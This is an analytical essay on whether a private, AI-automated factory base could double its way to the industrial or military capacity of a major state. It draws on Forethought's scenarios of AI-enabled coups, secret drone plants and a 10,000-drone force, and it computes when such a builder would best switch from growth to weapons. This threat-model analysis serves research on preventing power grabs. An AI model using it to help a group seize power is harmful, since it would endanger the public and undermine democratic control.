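# How many doublings separate a small private factory base from the industry of a major state, and how long they would take

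## What is the argument, and what does the sum consist of?

A state's military strength rests on its industry, which includes the mines, power plants, factories and machines that turn raw materials into weapons. Private groups own very little industry by comparison, but some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think automation could change this. If AI systems could run factories without human workers, and those factories could build more factories, a small industrial base might double repeatedly until it equalled that of a major state. How seriously to take this depends partly on a short calculation involving the size of the initial gap, the time the base takes to double, and whether it could keep doubling for long enough.

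### The claim and the reply

The question comes up in work on how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford organisation Forethought, distinguished three routes in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In a military coup, the plotters take control of existing armed forces. In "autocratisation", an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. In "self-built hard power", the group builds its own armed forces and the economic strength to support them, then uses them to overthrow the government.

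Only self-built hard power requires factories of one's own. Davidson described a secret version and an open one. In the secret version an AI company moves into robotics and owns a few plants that seem to make industrial robots while they actually turn out small military drones. Nobody works there, so nobody can report it. In the open version the company spreads over a longer period into materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, with general approval because the economy is booming. Eventually it owns so much industry that it could switch to weapons within a few months, and the threat of doing so might be enough. The arithmetic of doubling matters most for the open version, where the company's strength lies in the sheer size of its industrial base. (Davidson thinks that a coup might need only a small force, which is a separate question.)

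Sceptics find this hard to believe. Wiblin called it the strangest of the three routes, since a private group in the United States would be up against a very powerful military, and Davidson knew of no private group in history that had developed a new technology and then used it to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the general point that building a serious military force today takes many people a long time, and the state would notice and stop them. Even if the group had the best AI in the world, a sceptic could object that software can design a drone, but somebody still has to smelt the metal, wind the motors and generate the electricity, and the state has vastly more capacity to do all of that.

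The reply concedes that the group starts with almost nothing but disputes that it has to stay small. Once AI can do physical as well as mental work, factories no longer need workers and can produce more factories. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a company automates its own staff, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and versatile robots on a vast scale. When officials who fear a monopoly move to split it into smaller firms, its chief executive has the robots make small drones for use against military and political leaders. The scenario depends on what Forethought calls an "industrial explosion", which is rapid growth in physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves.

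### Why a stock that copies itself grows exponentially

A factory that makes 100,000 cars a year will have made a million after ten years, but there will still be only one factory. The total number of cars grows by the same amount each year because the capacity to make them stays the same. If a set of factories can instead build a copy of itself in a year, there will be two sets after one year, four after two and eight after three, because every set already built helps to build the next ones. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, and the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is the same at every size.

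A carmaker that sells its cars to buy a second factory depends on customers, on other firms to supply the machines, and on people to staff the new plant. The customers are the least of these problems for a builder who wants power. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another reader answered with a comparison to the computer game Factorio, in which someone who builds automated factories on an alien planet does not need the local animals to want the product.

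In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that whole economies do not already double every year or two because extra factories are of little use without more workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, industry could manufacture its workers along with everything else.

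The whole argument depends on self-reproducing capital, which means machines, robots, factories and power plants that together can make more of all of themselves without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) stresses that a single robot probably could not copy itself. A whole array of plants could, with each plant making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that together they produce every machine in the array.

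Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen can move to the remaining one, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people, and Binder expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then. A private builder with a fixed staff could also grow twentyfold this way. But to grow a thousandfold with people still doing one task in twenty, the builder would need fifty times as many employees as at the start, and a secret or disloyal project can't easily hire them.

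Economists have a simple model for capital of this kind. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique of forecasts that rely on the model, gives its central feature. In ordinary growth models, output depends on both capital and labour, and adding machines to a fixed workforce yields less and less. In the simplest "AK" model, output is just a constant A times the stock of capital K, so the returns never diminish. From there it takes one more step to get a growth rate. Suppose the owners put a share s of output back into new capital, and a share d of the existing stock wears out each year. The stock then grows at the yearly rate

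> g = sA − d

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that each $100 of capital makes $50 of new goods a year and $8 of that capital wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate g is 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42. If they reinvest only half, g is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. Growth falls by more than half because the wear stays the same however much the owners consume.

The growth rate g is a continuous rate: new machines start to contribute as soon as they exist, without waiting for the end of the year. After t years the stock has multiplied by e to the power gt, where e is about 2.718. It has doubled when that factor equals 2, which happens when gt equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Hence

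> doubling time = 0.693 / g

In the invented example the doubling time is about 20 months with full reinvestment and about four years with half. A rate of 0.8 a year, which appears in *Part 1*, means a doubling about every ten months. (It does not mean growth of 80 percent a year. A stock that grows continuously at that rate is 2.2 times as large after twelve months.)

The formula for g does not include the size of the stock, so a small base takes no longer to double than a large one. The reply to the sceptic depends on this. *Part 1* makes a similar point about whole economies: the maximum growth rate is the same whether the fast-growing economy evolves out of an existing one or somebody builds it from scratch. But a base cannot contain a tenth of a chip factory, so below some minimum size it cannot make everything needed to copy itself, and the formula does not apply.

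### The two formulas

Call the builder's initial stock of factories, machines and robots the seed, and the industrial capacity of the state the target, and measure both in the same unit, usually dollars. Parity is the moment when the builder's capacity equals the target. The number of doublings between seed and parity, the doubling count N, is the power to which one must raise 2 to get the ratio of target to seed:

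> N = log₂(target / seed)

and the length of the climb is

> time to parity = N × doubling time

A seed of $1 billion, for example, would have to grow a thousandfold to reach a target of $1 trillion. That takes about ten doublings (more precisely, 9.97), since ten doublings multiply the seed by 1,024. Parity would come after ten years if each doubling took one year, five years if each took six months, and thirty years if each took three years.

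The wait depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the gap. If the target turns out to be twice as large as expected, the builder needs only one more doubling. If the gap is a millionfold rather than a thousandfold, the count rises only from ten doublings to twenty. But if each doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole climb. A rough estimate of the gap is therefore enough for most purposes, but the doubling time has to be known more precisely.

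Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) contains the most extreme version of this sum, which compares a single company with the rest of the world. A company that started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion held everywhere else. The result depends on whether physical capital could double that quickly.

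### What the formulas take for granted

Four assumptions are built into these two lines.

- The seed can reproduce every part of itself, from chips to power plants, although *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* observes that at present not even a whole country makes every essential input on its own.
- The builder reinvests everything, whereas private investment in the United States comes to only about 18 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*.
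- The doubling time is constant, which on Forethought's account holds only while robot technology stays the same and resources do not run short.
- The target stands still, because a state that grew as fast as the builder would keep the ratio between them where it was.

If the seed is incomplete, the owners consume part of the output, or the state grows, matching the state's industry will take longer than the formula implies, and it may never happen. Better technology would shorten the doubling time and therefore the total time, while scarce materials would lengthen both.

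### What exists in late 2026

No fully self-reproducing industrial base exists today. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion once AI can do human work, wrote in August 2026 that "the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist." News reports since then on the most automated robot factories support this.

On 12 September the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's own robots unstack, stack, load and carry things there alongside human operators. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reported that the robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage. This is a more modest role than the trade press suggested when it greeted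 the plant as a case of robots making robots. The planned output also seems to be based on human working hours. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, less than one full-time working year, while a line that never stopped would make more than 52,000 a year.

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, launched a line for its humanoid robot IRON four days earlier. The company says machines carry out more than 80 percent of the core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). The same article lists the robots' first jobs as greeting customers in XPeng's shops, guiding visitors, carrying out inspections and handling small items, but not building factories. The schedule has also slipped a little. By 26 November, production was due to start in January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG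 IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026).

A line that assembled robots without human help would meet the definition only if other automated plants made the chips, motors, steel and electricity it used. The world's stock of robots is growing, and by Forethought's count its most recent doubling took six years, but that growth still depends on human labour.

The two formulas measure time from the day a complete seed begins to run, so they leave out the time it takes to develop one. Some of the doubt about fast timetables applies to that development time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of very capable workers is the main thing holding back advanced physical technology. If some machines are simply hard to develop, millions of tireless AI engineers may still need a long time. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman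 AI* predicts that the robot revolution will take "decades at best", because physical projects need plans, approvals and people. Its example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. Such delays matter most before a seed exists, when people still do most of the work, but some would continue afterward because a factory without workers also needs land and permits.

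## How large is the gap between a private seed and a state's industry?

The number of doublings depends only on the sizes of the seed and the target. Nobody has built a self-reproducing base, so nobody knows what the seed would cost. Official figures for the target, American capital, run from about $5 trillion to more than $90 trillion, depending on what they include. Doubling or halving either number changes the count by only one, so round figures will do.

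### Three sizes of seed

One billion dollars is roughly the price of a modern drone factory. Anduril, an American weapons company, announced in January 2025 that it would spend about that much on a plant in Ohio. Ten billion dollars buys one very large car or battery plant. Toyota put nearly $14 billion into a battery factory in North Carolina.

A private seed of $100 billion would have to come from one of the largest technology companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so $100 billion is about half its capital budget for the year. Spending at this level strains even Alphabet. In the second quarter, its capital spending more than doubled from a year earlier, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, fell by 74 percent.

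If Alphabet spent $100 billion on factories instead, that would be a large order even for a whole country. Private spending on factory buildings in the United States totaled $219 billion in 2025, according to *Private fixed investment*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The comparison is inexact because much of Alphabet's money would go to the machines inside, which the $219 billion leaves out.

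In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from RoboFab, a small plant owned by the American robot maker Agility. It has 70,000 square feet of floor and currently makes 150 to 500 humanoid robots a year. Agility's target is 10,000 a year with a staff of 500, and Denain and Rivière assume that about 60 percent of that output is realistic. At the same output per square foot, the world could make 10 million humanoids a year in about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas, each making half a million.

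A robot factory makes little of each robot itself, so a single plant of that size would have trouble getting enough parts. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 precision reducers, which are gears that trade a motor's speed for force at the joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's present output of two common types, planetary and cycloidal reducers, is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so the plant would need all of it. They expect reducer production to grow, and the shortage might last only a few years.

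The builder of a $10 billion seed would therefore have to split the money among mines, smelters, gear works, machine shops, power stations and an assembly hall much smaller than a $10 billion robot factory. The counts below assume the builder has fitted all of these into the budget, which is especially generous to the smallest seed. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion, so a builder with $1 billion would have to buy advanced chips or make do with simpler ones. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that simpler chips would be much easier to produce in quantity, because the lithography used for the most advanced ones is the hard part to expand.

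### Why a data centre is not a seed

The technology companies' spending does not create a seed, because what it buys cannot make more of itself. Alphabet alone is investing twice the largest sum considered here, but about 60 percent of its planned spending goes on servers and the other 40 percent on data centres and networking equipment. A data centre turns electricity into computation and cannot make servers or steel beams.

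In the growth formula g = sA − d, what matters is output that can become new capital. *Part 1* treats data centres on this basis. In its model, the operator owns the servers and sells computing to every other industry, as a power company sells electricity, while machinery, metals and construction make up most of a fast-growing economy.

Computing is also the part of a seed that would run out last. *Part 1* prices a server with eight AI chips at about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. It combines this with a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computation matches a human brain, and finds that one server could replace more than a hundred workers. At the higher price, $100 billion buys about 235,000 servers, which on the central estimate could do the thinking for some 30 million workers. That is more than twice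 the number employed in American manufacturing, which is under 13 million, but the $100 billion would not buy any factories for them to work in. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true number of workers could be far lower.

A company with large data centres might find some use for their buildings and power connections in a factory complex, and it can sell computing and buy factories with the proceeds. Its AI could also design the machines. These advantages make a seed easier to pay for and run, but the company has no self-reproducing capital until it builds one.

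### The American target in dollars

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) keeps the official accounts of the country's capital. Its director explains in a blog post (Arora, 2026) that these accounts cover long-lived assets used in production: structures, equipment, and intellectual property such as software, research and entertainment originals. The "current-cost net stock" is what it would cost to replace these assets at today's prices, minus an allowance for age and wear.

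By this measure American manufacturing had $5.46 trillion of capital in 2022 and $5.68 trillion in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial reprint of the BEA's table. Forethought's work on the industrial explosion uses the 2022 figure, rounded down to $5.4 trillion, but misprints it as "$5.4bn" and the sector's yearly output as "$2.6bn", when both should be trillions. The error doesn't affect the ratio between them, which Forethought used to estimate the doubling time. But in a count of doublings, it would make a builder with $1 billion seem 2.4 doublings away from the whole of American manufacturing, when the right number is 12.4.

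Manufacturing leaves out power stations, mines, railways and the construction industry's equipment, all of which an industrial base needs. A wider target is the capital of the entire economy, which Binder estimates at roughly $50 trillion in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. The official total is much higher, at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024 (FRED, *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*). Part of the difference may be due to the age of the data, because Binder starts from input-output tables for 2017, when the official total was $59.7 trillion.

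Much of the $91.5 trillion is housing, which a builder of factories does not need to match. According to BEA's *Fixed Assets by Type*, the total includes houses and apartments even when the owner lives there. Without housing, the stock was $56.6 trillion at the end of 2024 and $59.4 trillion a year later, according to FRED's *All Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Structures, Equipment, and Intellectual Property Products*. So $50 trillion, whatever its origin, is a reasonable round number for everything except homes, though it still includes many shops, schools and offices.

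The doubling counts for the three seeds are then as follows.

| Target | Seed of $1 billion | Seed of $10 billion | Seed of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing capital, $5.4 trillion | 12.4 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| US capital, round figure, $50 trillion | 15.6 | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| All US fixed assets including housing, $91.5 trillion | 16.5 | 13.2 | 9.8 |

For the top left entry, the $5.4 trillion target is 5,400 times the $1 billion seed. Twelve doublings multiply the seed by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so the builder reaches the target during the thirteenth doubling.

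The first row, or a figure a little above it, is probably the right comparison, because the argument is about the capacity to produce weapons and the machines that make them. Another reasonable choice is to count only equipment, across the whole economy. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* puts nonresidential equipment at $10.6 trillion in 2024, which would add almost exactly one doubling to each count in the first row. The $50 trillion row makes sense only for a builder who wants to match the whole economy behind the state, including the parts that feed, treat and educate people.

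### Why dollars can mislead

The dollar value of capital can rise without anyone building anything. In FRED's table, the value of all American fixed assets rose 27 percent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, from $68.2 trillion to $86.4 trillion. Most of that increase came from the higher cost of replacing existing buildings and machines.

The figures also include capital that few people would call industrial strength. Chemicals are the largest branch of American manufacturing by capital, with $1.58 trillion in 2023, compared with $885 billion for machinery, primary metals and fabricated metal products combined, in CEIC's figures. The chemical industry includes drug companies, and the BEA counts their research as capital. A builder who wanted to make drones and machine tools could do without most of that, and without the $546 billion held by makers of food, drink and tobacco.

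Depreciation has the opposite effect. An old steelworks may have lost most of its book value while still producing as much steel as ever, whereas a new private plant is recorded at full cost. The private builder can therefore look closer to the state in dollars than it is in tonnes.

China's capital stock is harder to measure because its statistical office does not regularly publish a figure comparable to the American one. Economists who estimate it have to decide how to price and write off decades of past investment, then convert the result into dollars. If a plant costs half as much to build in China as in the United States, an estimate at market exchange rates will count the same plant as half as much capital. Moderate errors in the estimate have only a small effect on the number of doublings. If Chinese manufacturing capital were twice the American figure, each number in the first row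 of the table would rise by one, and if it were four times as large, by two.

### The same count in electricity, steel and robots

Measuring industry in physical units avoids the problem of prices. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and China more than 10,000. The gap in steel is much wider, since the United States produces about 80 million tonnes a year and China roughly a billion.

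The usual source for robots is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which counts industrial robots in use. China had 2,027,000 of them in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). For the United States, the German trade magazine Computer & Automation gives the IFR's figure of 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, which comes to about 390,000 robots for nearly 13 million such workers. The gap is widening. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States almost 38,500. China therefore installed nearly as many robots in one year as the United States has in total.

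A large industrial firm might have a one-gigawatt power station that runs continuously, a steelworks that makes a million tonnes a year, and 10,000 industrial robots.

| Unit | The firm | United States | China | Doublings to match US | Doublings to match China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per year | 8.8 TWh | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Steel made per year | 1 million tonnes | about 80 million tonnes | about 1,000 million tonnes | 6.3 | 10.0 |
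| Industrial robots in use | 10,000 | about 390,000 | about 2,030,000 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

The same firm is about five doublings from the United States in robots and nine in electricity because its proportions differ from the country's. A version of American manufacturing shrunk to $100 billion, with every branch kept in proportion, would be one fifty-fourth the size of the original. It would have about 7,200 robots, make about 1.5 million tonnes of steel, and be 5.8 doublings from the original on every measure. The imagined firm has more robots than the scaled-down version and makes less steel, so it is fewer than 5.8 doublings away in robots and more in steel.

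Homes, shops and offices use most of the electricity in the United States, so total generation there is closer to a measure of the whole economy than of its factories. Industry uses roughly a quarter of American electricity and about two-thirds of China's. To match industrial use alone, the firm would need about 7.0 doublings for the United States and 9.6 for China.

Real companies differ from the country even more than this imaginary one does. *Part 1* puts a server's power draw at about 12 kilowatts, so the 235,000 servers in the $100 billion of data centres would use about 25 terawatt-hours a year if they ran continuously. Measured by electricity use, their owner would be only 7.5 doublings from everything the United States generates, closer than the firm with its own power station. But the owner need not generate any electricity, and it makes no steel, so no number of doublings would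 bring its steel output up to the country's.

Robots are probably the worst of these units. By Computer & Automation's figures, China has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, not much more than half the American density, because so many people still work in its factories. A count of robots therefore leaves out much of what Chinese industry can do. It also treats all robots as equal. A plant that made half a million humanoids a year, like the Texas-sized ones above, would produce more robots in less than ten months than the entire American stock of industrial robots. By that count, its owner would have reached parity with the United States even if it had no blast furnaces or power stations.

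Measuring in steel might also understate the gap a little. The mix of industries that reproduces fastest is heavy in machinery and metals, so a well-designed seed would make more steel for its value than the American economy does. It would therefore need fewer doublings to match that economy in steel than in dollars. Steel is still a relevant measure, because weapons and new factories both need it.

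Matching China would take 1.2 more doublings than matching the United States in total electricity, 2.4 more in robots and 3.6 more in steel. The highest count matters most for a builder who has to make everything at home, because the base cannot match the state's industry until its slowest essential part has caught up. A builder who can shift investment between branches could shorten that wait by putting more into whichever is furthest behind.

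### How much an error matters

All these numbers are rough, so it helps to know what a mistake costs. Suppose the true target is ten times as large as the estimate. Then

> N = log₂(10 × target / seed) = log₂(target / seed) + 3.32

and the builder needs 3.3 more doublings, whatever the starting figures were. The same holds if the seed turns out to be worth only a tenth of what the builder thought. An error in the other direction takes 3.3 doublings off.

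Most of the disagreements about data in this section are much smaller than tenfold. The price rise of 2020 to 2022 changes the count by about a third of a doubling, and the difference between Binder's $50 trillion and the official $91.5 trillion changes it by 0.9. Using the 2023 manufacturing figure instead of the 2022 one adds less than a tenth. The choice of which state to match, and in what, matters more, so debating it is a better use of time than refining the statistics. Going from manufacturing to the $50 trillion figure adds 3.2 doublings, and going from American to Chinese steel adds 3.6.

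The seed is harder to estimate, because there is no existing one to price. A tenfold error is possible, and if the seed were ten times smaller than estimated, the builder would need 3.3 more doublings. If the target were also ten times larger than estimated, the increase would be 6.6. The same error matters proportionally more to a builder who starts closer to the target. An extra 3.3 doublings adds about a fifth to the total for a seed of $1 billion against $50 trillion, but more than half for a seed of $100 billion against American manufacturing.

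An incomplete seed is a different kind of mistake, because the logarithm does not reduce its effect. Suppose a builder makes nine-tenths of what its factories need and buys the rest, such as chips and precision gears. If the proportions stay the same, its purchases double every time the base does, so after ten doublings it has to buy about a thousand times as many chips and gears. At $1 billion of output a year, it needs $100 million of parts, which any large supplier could sell. At $1 trillion a year, it needs $100 billion of them, quite possibly from companies in the state it is trying to overtake.

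## Must a challenger match the whole industrial base?

Most American factories make food, medicines, cars and other goods that have little to do with war, so a group that wanted to overthrow the government might not need to match them all. The threshold could be the state's total industry, only the part that makes weapons, or a force just large enough to seize a capital or a few key sites. These thresholds are so far apart that a group can be twelve doublings short of one and already past another.

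### What a lower threshold saves

If the builder only has to match a fraction f of the target, the doubling count falls by

> doublings saved = log₂(1 / f)

whatever the size of the seed. A threshold at half the target saves one doubling, a threshold at 5 percent saves 4.3, and a threshold at 1 percent saves 6.6.

Weapons account for perhaps 5 percent of American manufacturing output. The United States has recently spent around $1 trillion a year on its military, but most of that goes on pay, fuel, maintenance and research. Weapons and other equipment cost roughly $170 billion in a typical recent year, or 6.5 percent of the $2.6 trillion that American manufacturing produces. Some of the $170 billion pays for software and services that factories don't make, which brings the share closer to 5 percent. This share covers suppliers as well as assembly plants, because the price of a missile includes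 its steel, chips and electricity.

| Threshold | Size | Seed of $1 billion | Seed of $10 billion | Seed of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US manufacturing capital | $5.4 trillion | 12.4 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| The 5 percent that makes weapons | $270 billion | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 small drones at an assumed $5,000 each | $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row mean that the seed is large enough from the start. A $1 billion base that made $500 million of goods a year could produce $50 million of drones in about five weeks, or in a year if each drone cost ten times as much. If 10,000 drones are enough, a challenger doesn't need exponential growth to build them, and the sceptic's point about the size of the state's industry is irrelevant.

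### The case for 10,000 drones

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Davidson for the smallest set of robots that would allow a coup, and whether to picture millions of drones. Davidson thought the number could be surprisingly low, "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". He had in mind machines that AI would pilot and that would obey the group staging the coup, so the group would not need to win over soldiers.

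He based the number on past military coups, not on a calculation. Coup leaders did not have to defeat the rest of the army, and sometimes had only a few battalions. A battalion has up to about 1,000 soldiers, so three would have at most about 3,000, compared with some 1.3 million people on active duty in the American forces. That is a ratio of more than 400 to one, or nearly nine doublings. Small forces have often succeeded. Davidson counts about 400 coup attempts in the second half of the twentieth century. More than 200 of them succeeded, mostly outside mature democracies.

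Ten thousand drones is not many by the standards of a current war. A speaker at the Aspen Security Forum said Ukraine's top commander had told him that his forces used almost 7,000 on a single day in 2025. At that rate, 10,000 would last less than a day and a half. Ukraine has not defeated the Russian army even while using drones this quickly, so 10,000 would be enough only if most of the defenders did not fight.

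Davidson explained how a smaller force might beat a larger one in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. Filan could not see how a third of an army could beat the other two-thirds. Davidson agreed that it would lose if the two-thirds were united and knew it. But he thought a tenth could win if the others were unsure what their colleagues would do and each preferred to end up on the winning side. He was drawing on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will.

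The threshold depends on how the defenders behave. If the army stays united, the builder has to match all of it. If a tenth of that is enough, the threshold falls by 3.3 doublings, and if a few battalions are enough, it falls by nearly nine. Which case applies cannot be determined from estimates of industrial capacity.

A private drone force also seems a poor fit for the historical pattern. Military coup plotters belong to the army, so other officers can believe that the army is behind them. Filan raised this problem about mercenaries, who would find it harder to convince regular troops that the rest of the military had joined. Davidson could not think of a successful mercenary coup. The nearest case they discussed was Yevgeny Prigozhin's march towards Moscow in 2023. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, several times the size of three battalions, but turned back.

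The true minimum could therefore be far above 10,000. Wiblin had earlier mentioned millions or tens of millions of drones. Ten million at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion, which is 5.6 doublings above a $1 billion seed, so growth matters again if the minimum is that high.

### The weapons a state already has

If the defenders do unite, the builder faces weapons that the state has accumulated over decades. The US Navy has about 290 ships in its battle force and has recently received fewer than ten new ones a year. A private shipyard that matched that rate would need around thirty years or more to build an equal fleet.

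The same problem applies to the whole arsenal. Suppose it is worth ten years of purchases, or $1.7 trillion, and that new purchases only replace what wears out. (Ten years is a round assumption. The figure could be higher, because some ships and aircraft serve for decades, or lower, because the forces use up some missiles quickly.) A builder that started with no weapons and made $170 billion of them a year would need ten years to catch up, even if none of its own wore out.

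Fast growth does not help much before that point, because a builder who has been growing quickly has produced very little in the past. If weapons output grows steadily at rate g, everything made so far adds up to

> accumulated weapons = yearly output / g

If output doubles every year, g is 0.693 and the builder's total output to date equals 1.44 years of production at the current rate. When its yearly output matches the state's, the builder therefore has about $245 billion of weapons, compared with the state's $1.7 trillion. Its output has to double another 2.8 times before the two arsenals are equal.

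A state's existing stock protects it more in a short fight than in a long one. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Christian Brose, the president of Anduril, argues that the United States has built its forces for short wars, with expensive weapons that are hard to replace and thin stocks of munitions. Brose has an interest in making this argument, because Anduril sells cheaper weapons in large numbers. If he is right, a long war would favour whichever side could produce more. But an attempt to seize power would more likely be over quickly, while the state still had most of its original stock.

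Better weapons would also lower the threshold. If each dollar of the builder's weapons were as effective as four dollars of the state's, the builder would need a quarter as much weaponry, which would save two doublings. Davidson told Filan that a few automated factories might be enough to stage a coup if superintelligent AI could design "nanobots or just amazing drones", but he said this relied on the more science-fiction-like claims about such AI.

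### When to stop copying and start arming

A factory base cannot use the same steel and machine time both to make weapons and to copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate, which assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. Missiles don't count as reinvestment because they produce nothing. A fast-growing base makes the machinery, metals and energy that are most of what an arms industry needs, but it may have no plants for explosives or guidance systems.

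One option is for the challenger to make weapons while its industrial base grows. Binder calculates that an automated economy which reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of roughly every year. If the other half went on weapons, after five years the base would have doubled three times rather than five, and would be eight times its original size rather than 32 times.

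The other option is for the base to copy itself first and switch to weapons later. The best time to switch follows from the invented example in the first section, in which $100 of capital makes $50 of goods a year and $8 of it wears out. (American manufacturing has nearly the same ratio of output to capital.) If the base reinvests everything, it grows at a rate of 0.42 a year and doubles every 20 months. If it stops growing and only replaces what wears out, it can make $42 of weapons a year for each $100 of capital.

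Suppose the builder copies for one more week before switching to weapons. The base grows by a further 0.42/52, or about 0.8%, so arms production takes about 0.8% less time. This shortens the total time if it saves more than a week, which it does when arms production would otherwise take more than 1/0.42 years, or about 2.4 years. Arms production takes exactly that long when the base is worth as much as the arsenal it has to build. The quickest way to build a $1.7 trillion arsenal is therefore to copy until the base is worth $1.7 trillion and then switch all of it to weapons.

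| Value of the base at the switch | Years of arms production | Delay compared with the quickest route | Delay in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $212 billion | 19.0 | 11.7 years | 7.1 |
| $850 billion | 4.8 | 9 months | 0.4 |
| $1.7 trillion | 2.4 | none | 0 |
| $3.4 trillion | 1.2 | 6 months | 0.3 |
| $13.6 trillion | 0.3 | 2.9 years | 1.7 |

Switching from expanding the base to filling the arsenal one doubling too early or too late makes little difference. Switching three doublings too early is much worse, because the small base then needs 19 years to fill the arsenal, which delays completion by seven doubling times. Switching three doublings too late delays it by less than two doubling times.

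This also shows that the builder gains little by aiming to match only the existing arsenal. Growing from a seed of $1 billion to $1.7 trillion takes 10.7 doublings, and the 2.4 years of arms production take as long as another 1.4 doublings. The total is 12.2 after rounding, compared with 12.4 to match all of American manufacturing. If the arsenal were worth twenty years of purchases instead of ten, matching it would take one more doubling and be harder than matching American manufacturing.

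The calculation assumes that the whole base can switch to weapons production at once. Davidson estimates that the switch would take a few months, which would add little to the 2.4 years, but building missing explosives plants could take longer. A bigger problem is that the quickest plan leaves the builder unarmed for nearly 18 years, at 20 months per doubling. A builder who expects the state to intervene has a reason to arm early, even though this slows growth and causes a longer delay when the base is smaller.

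### Does industry still decide?

Binder thinks a challenger must match the whole industrial base. He points out that military planners worried about war with the Soviet Union took up input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to find out how quickly industry could switch to making arms. An automated economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so he thinks it could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. A country with few people could then have more firepower than a populous one without such an economy. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that much now depends, for the United States and Europe, on whether they can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors.

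In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. On that view, a challenger who reached parity would need only one more doubling to win.

These arguments are strongest for two states in a long contest in which neither stops the other from building. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats the resources behind national power as only one of three dimensions. Another is deterrence and the projection of force, and the third is a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out military intervention, and says that a government would have very strong security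 reasons to act against a company whose industry could become military power. A reader of the Forethought post on LessWrong thought even a small nation could outgrow the world, but only if it had a sizeable head start and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a severe trade embargo.

Some of these other sources of power can be included in the calculation. If a state's allies supply as many weapons as it makes itself, the builder needs one more doubling to match them all. Taxes can delay the builder more. In the invented example, a tax of one-fifth on output would cut the growth rate from 0.42 to 0.32 and lengthen each doubling from 20 months to 26. Growing from $1 billion to the size of all American manufacturing would then take about 27 years instead of 20, and the state could spend the tax revenue on its own forces.

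A country with nuclear weapons may deter a rival without matching its industry. Even a rival with ten times the industry may not dare to attack a country with a few hundred warheads that would survive a first strike. Nuclear weapons matter less against a private builder at home, since a government is unlikely to use one on a factory in its own country.

The law is probably the state's best defence against that builder. While the base is small, a court order or an inspection takes the government almost no effort and doesn't require industrial superiority. But the law protects the state only if officials enforce it. Wiblin suggested that a president might ally with the company and leave it alone, and Davidson agreed that this would make the scenario more plausible. A builder with that protection might never have to match the state's industry or its arsenal.

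## How long would one doubling take?

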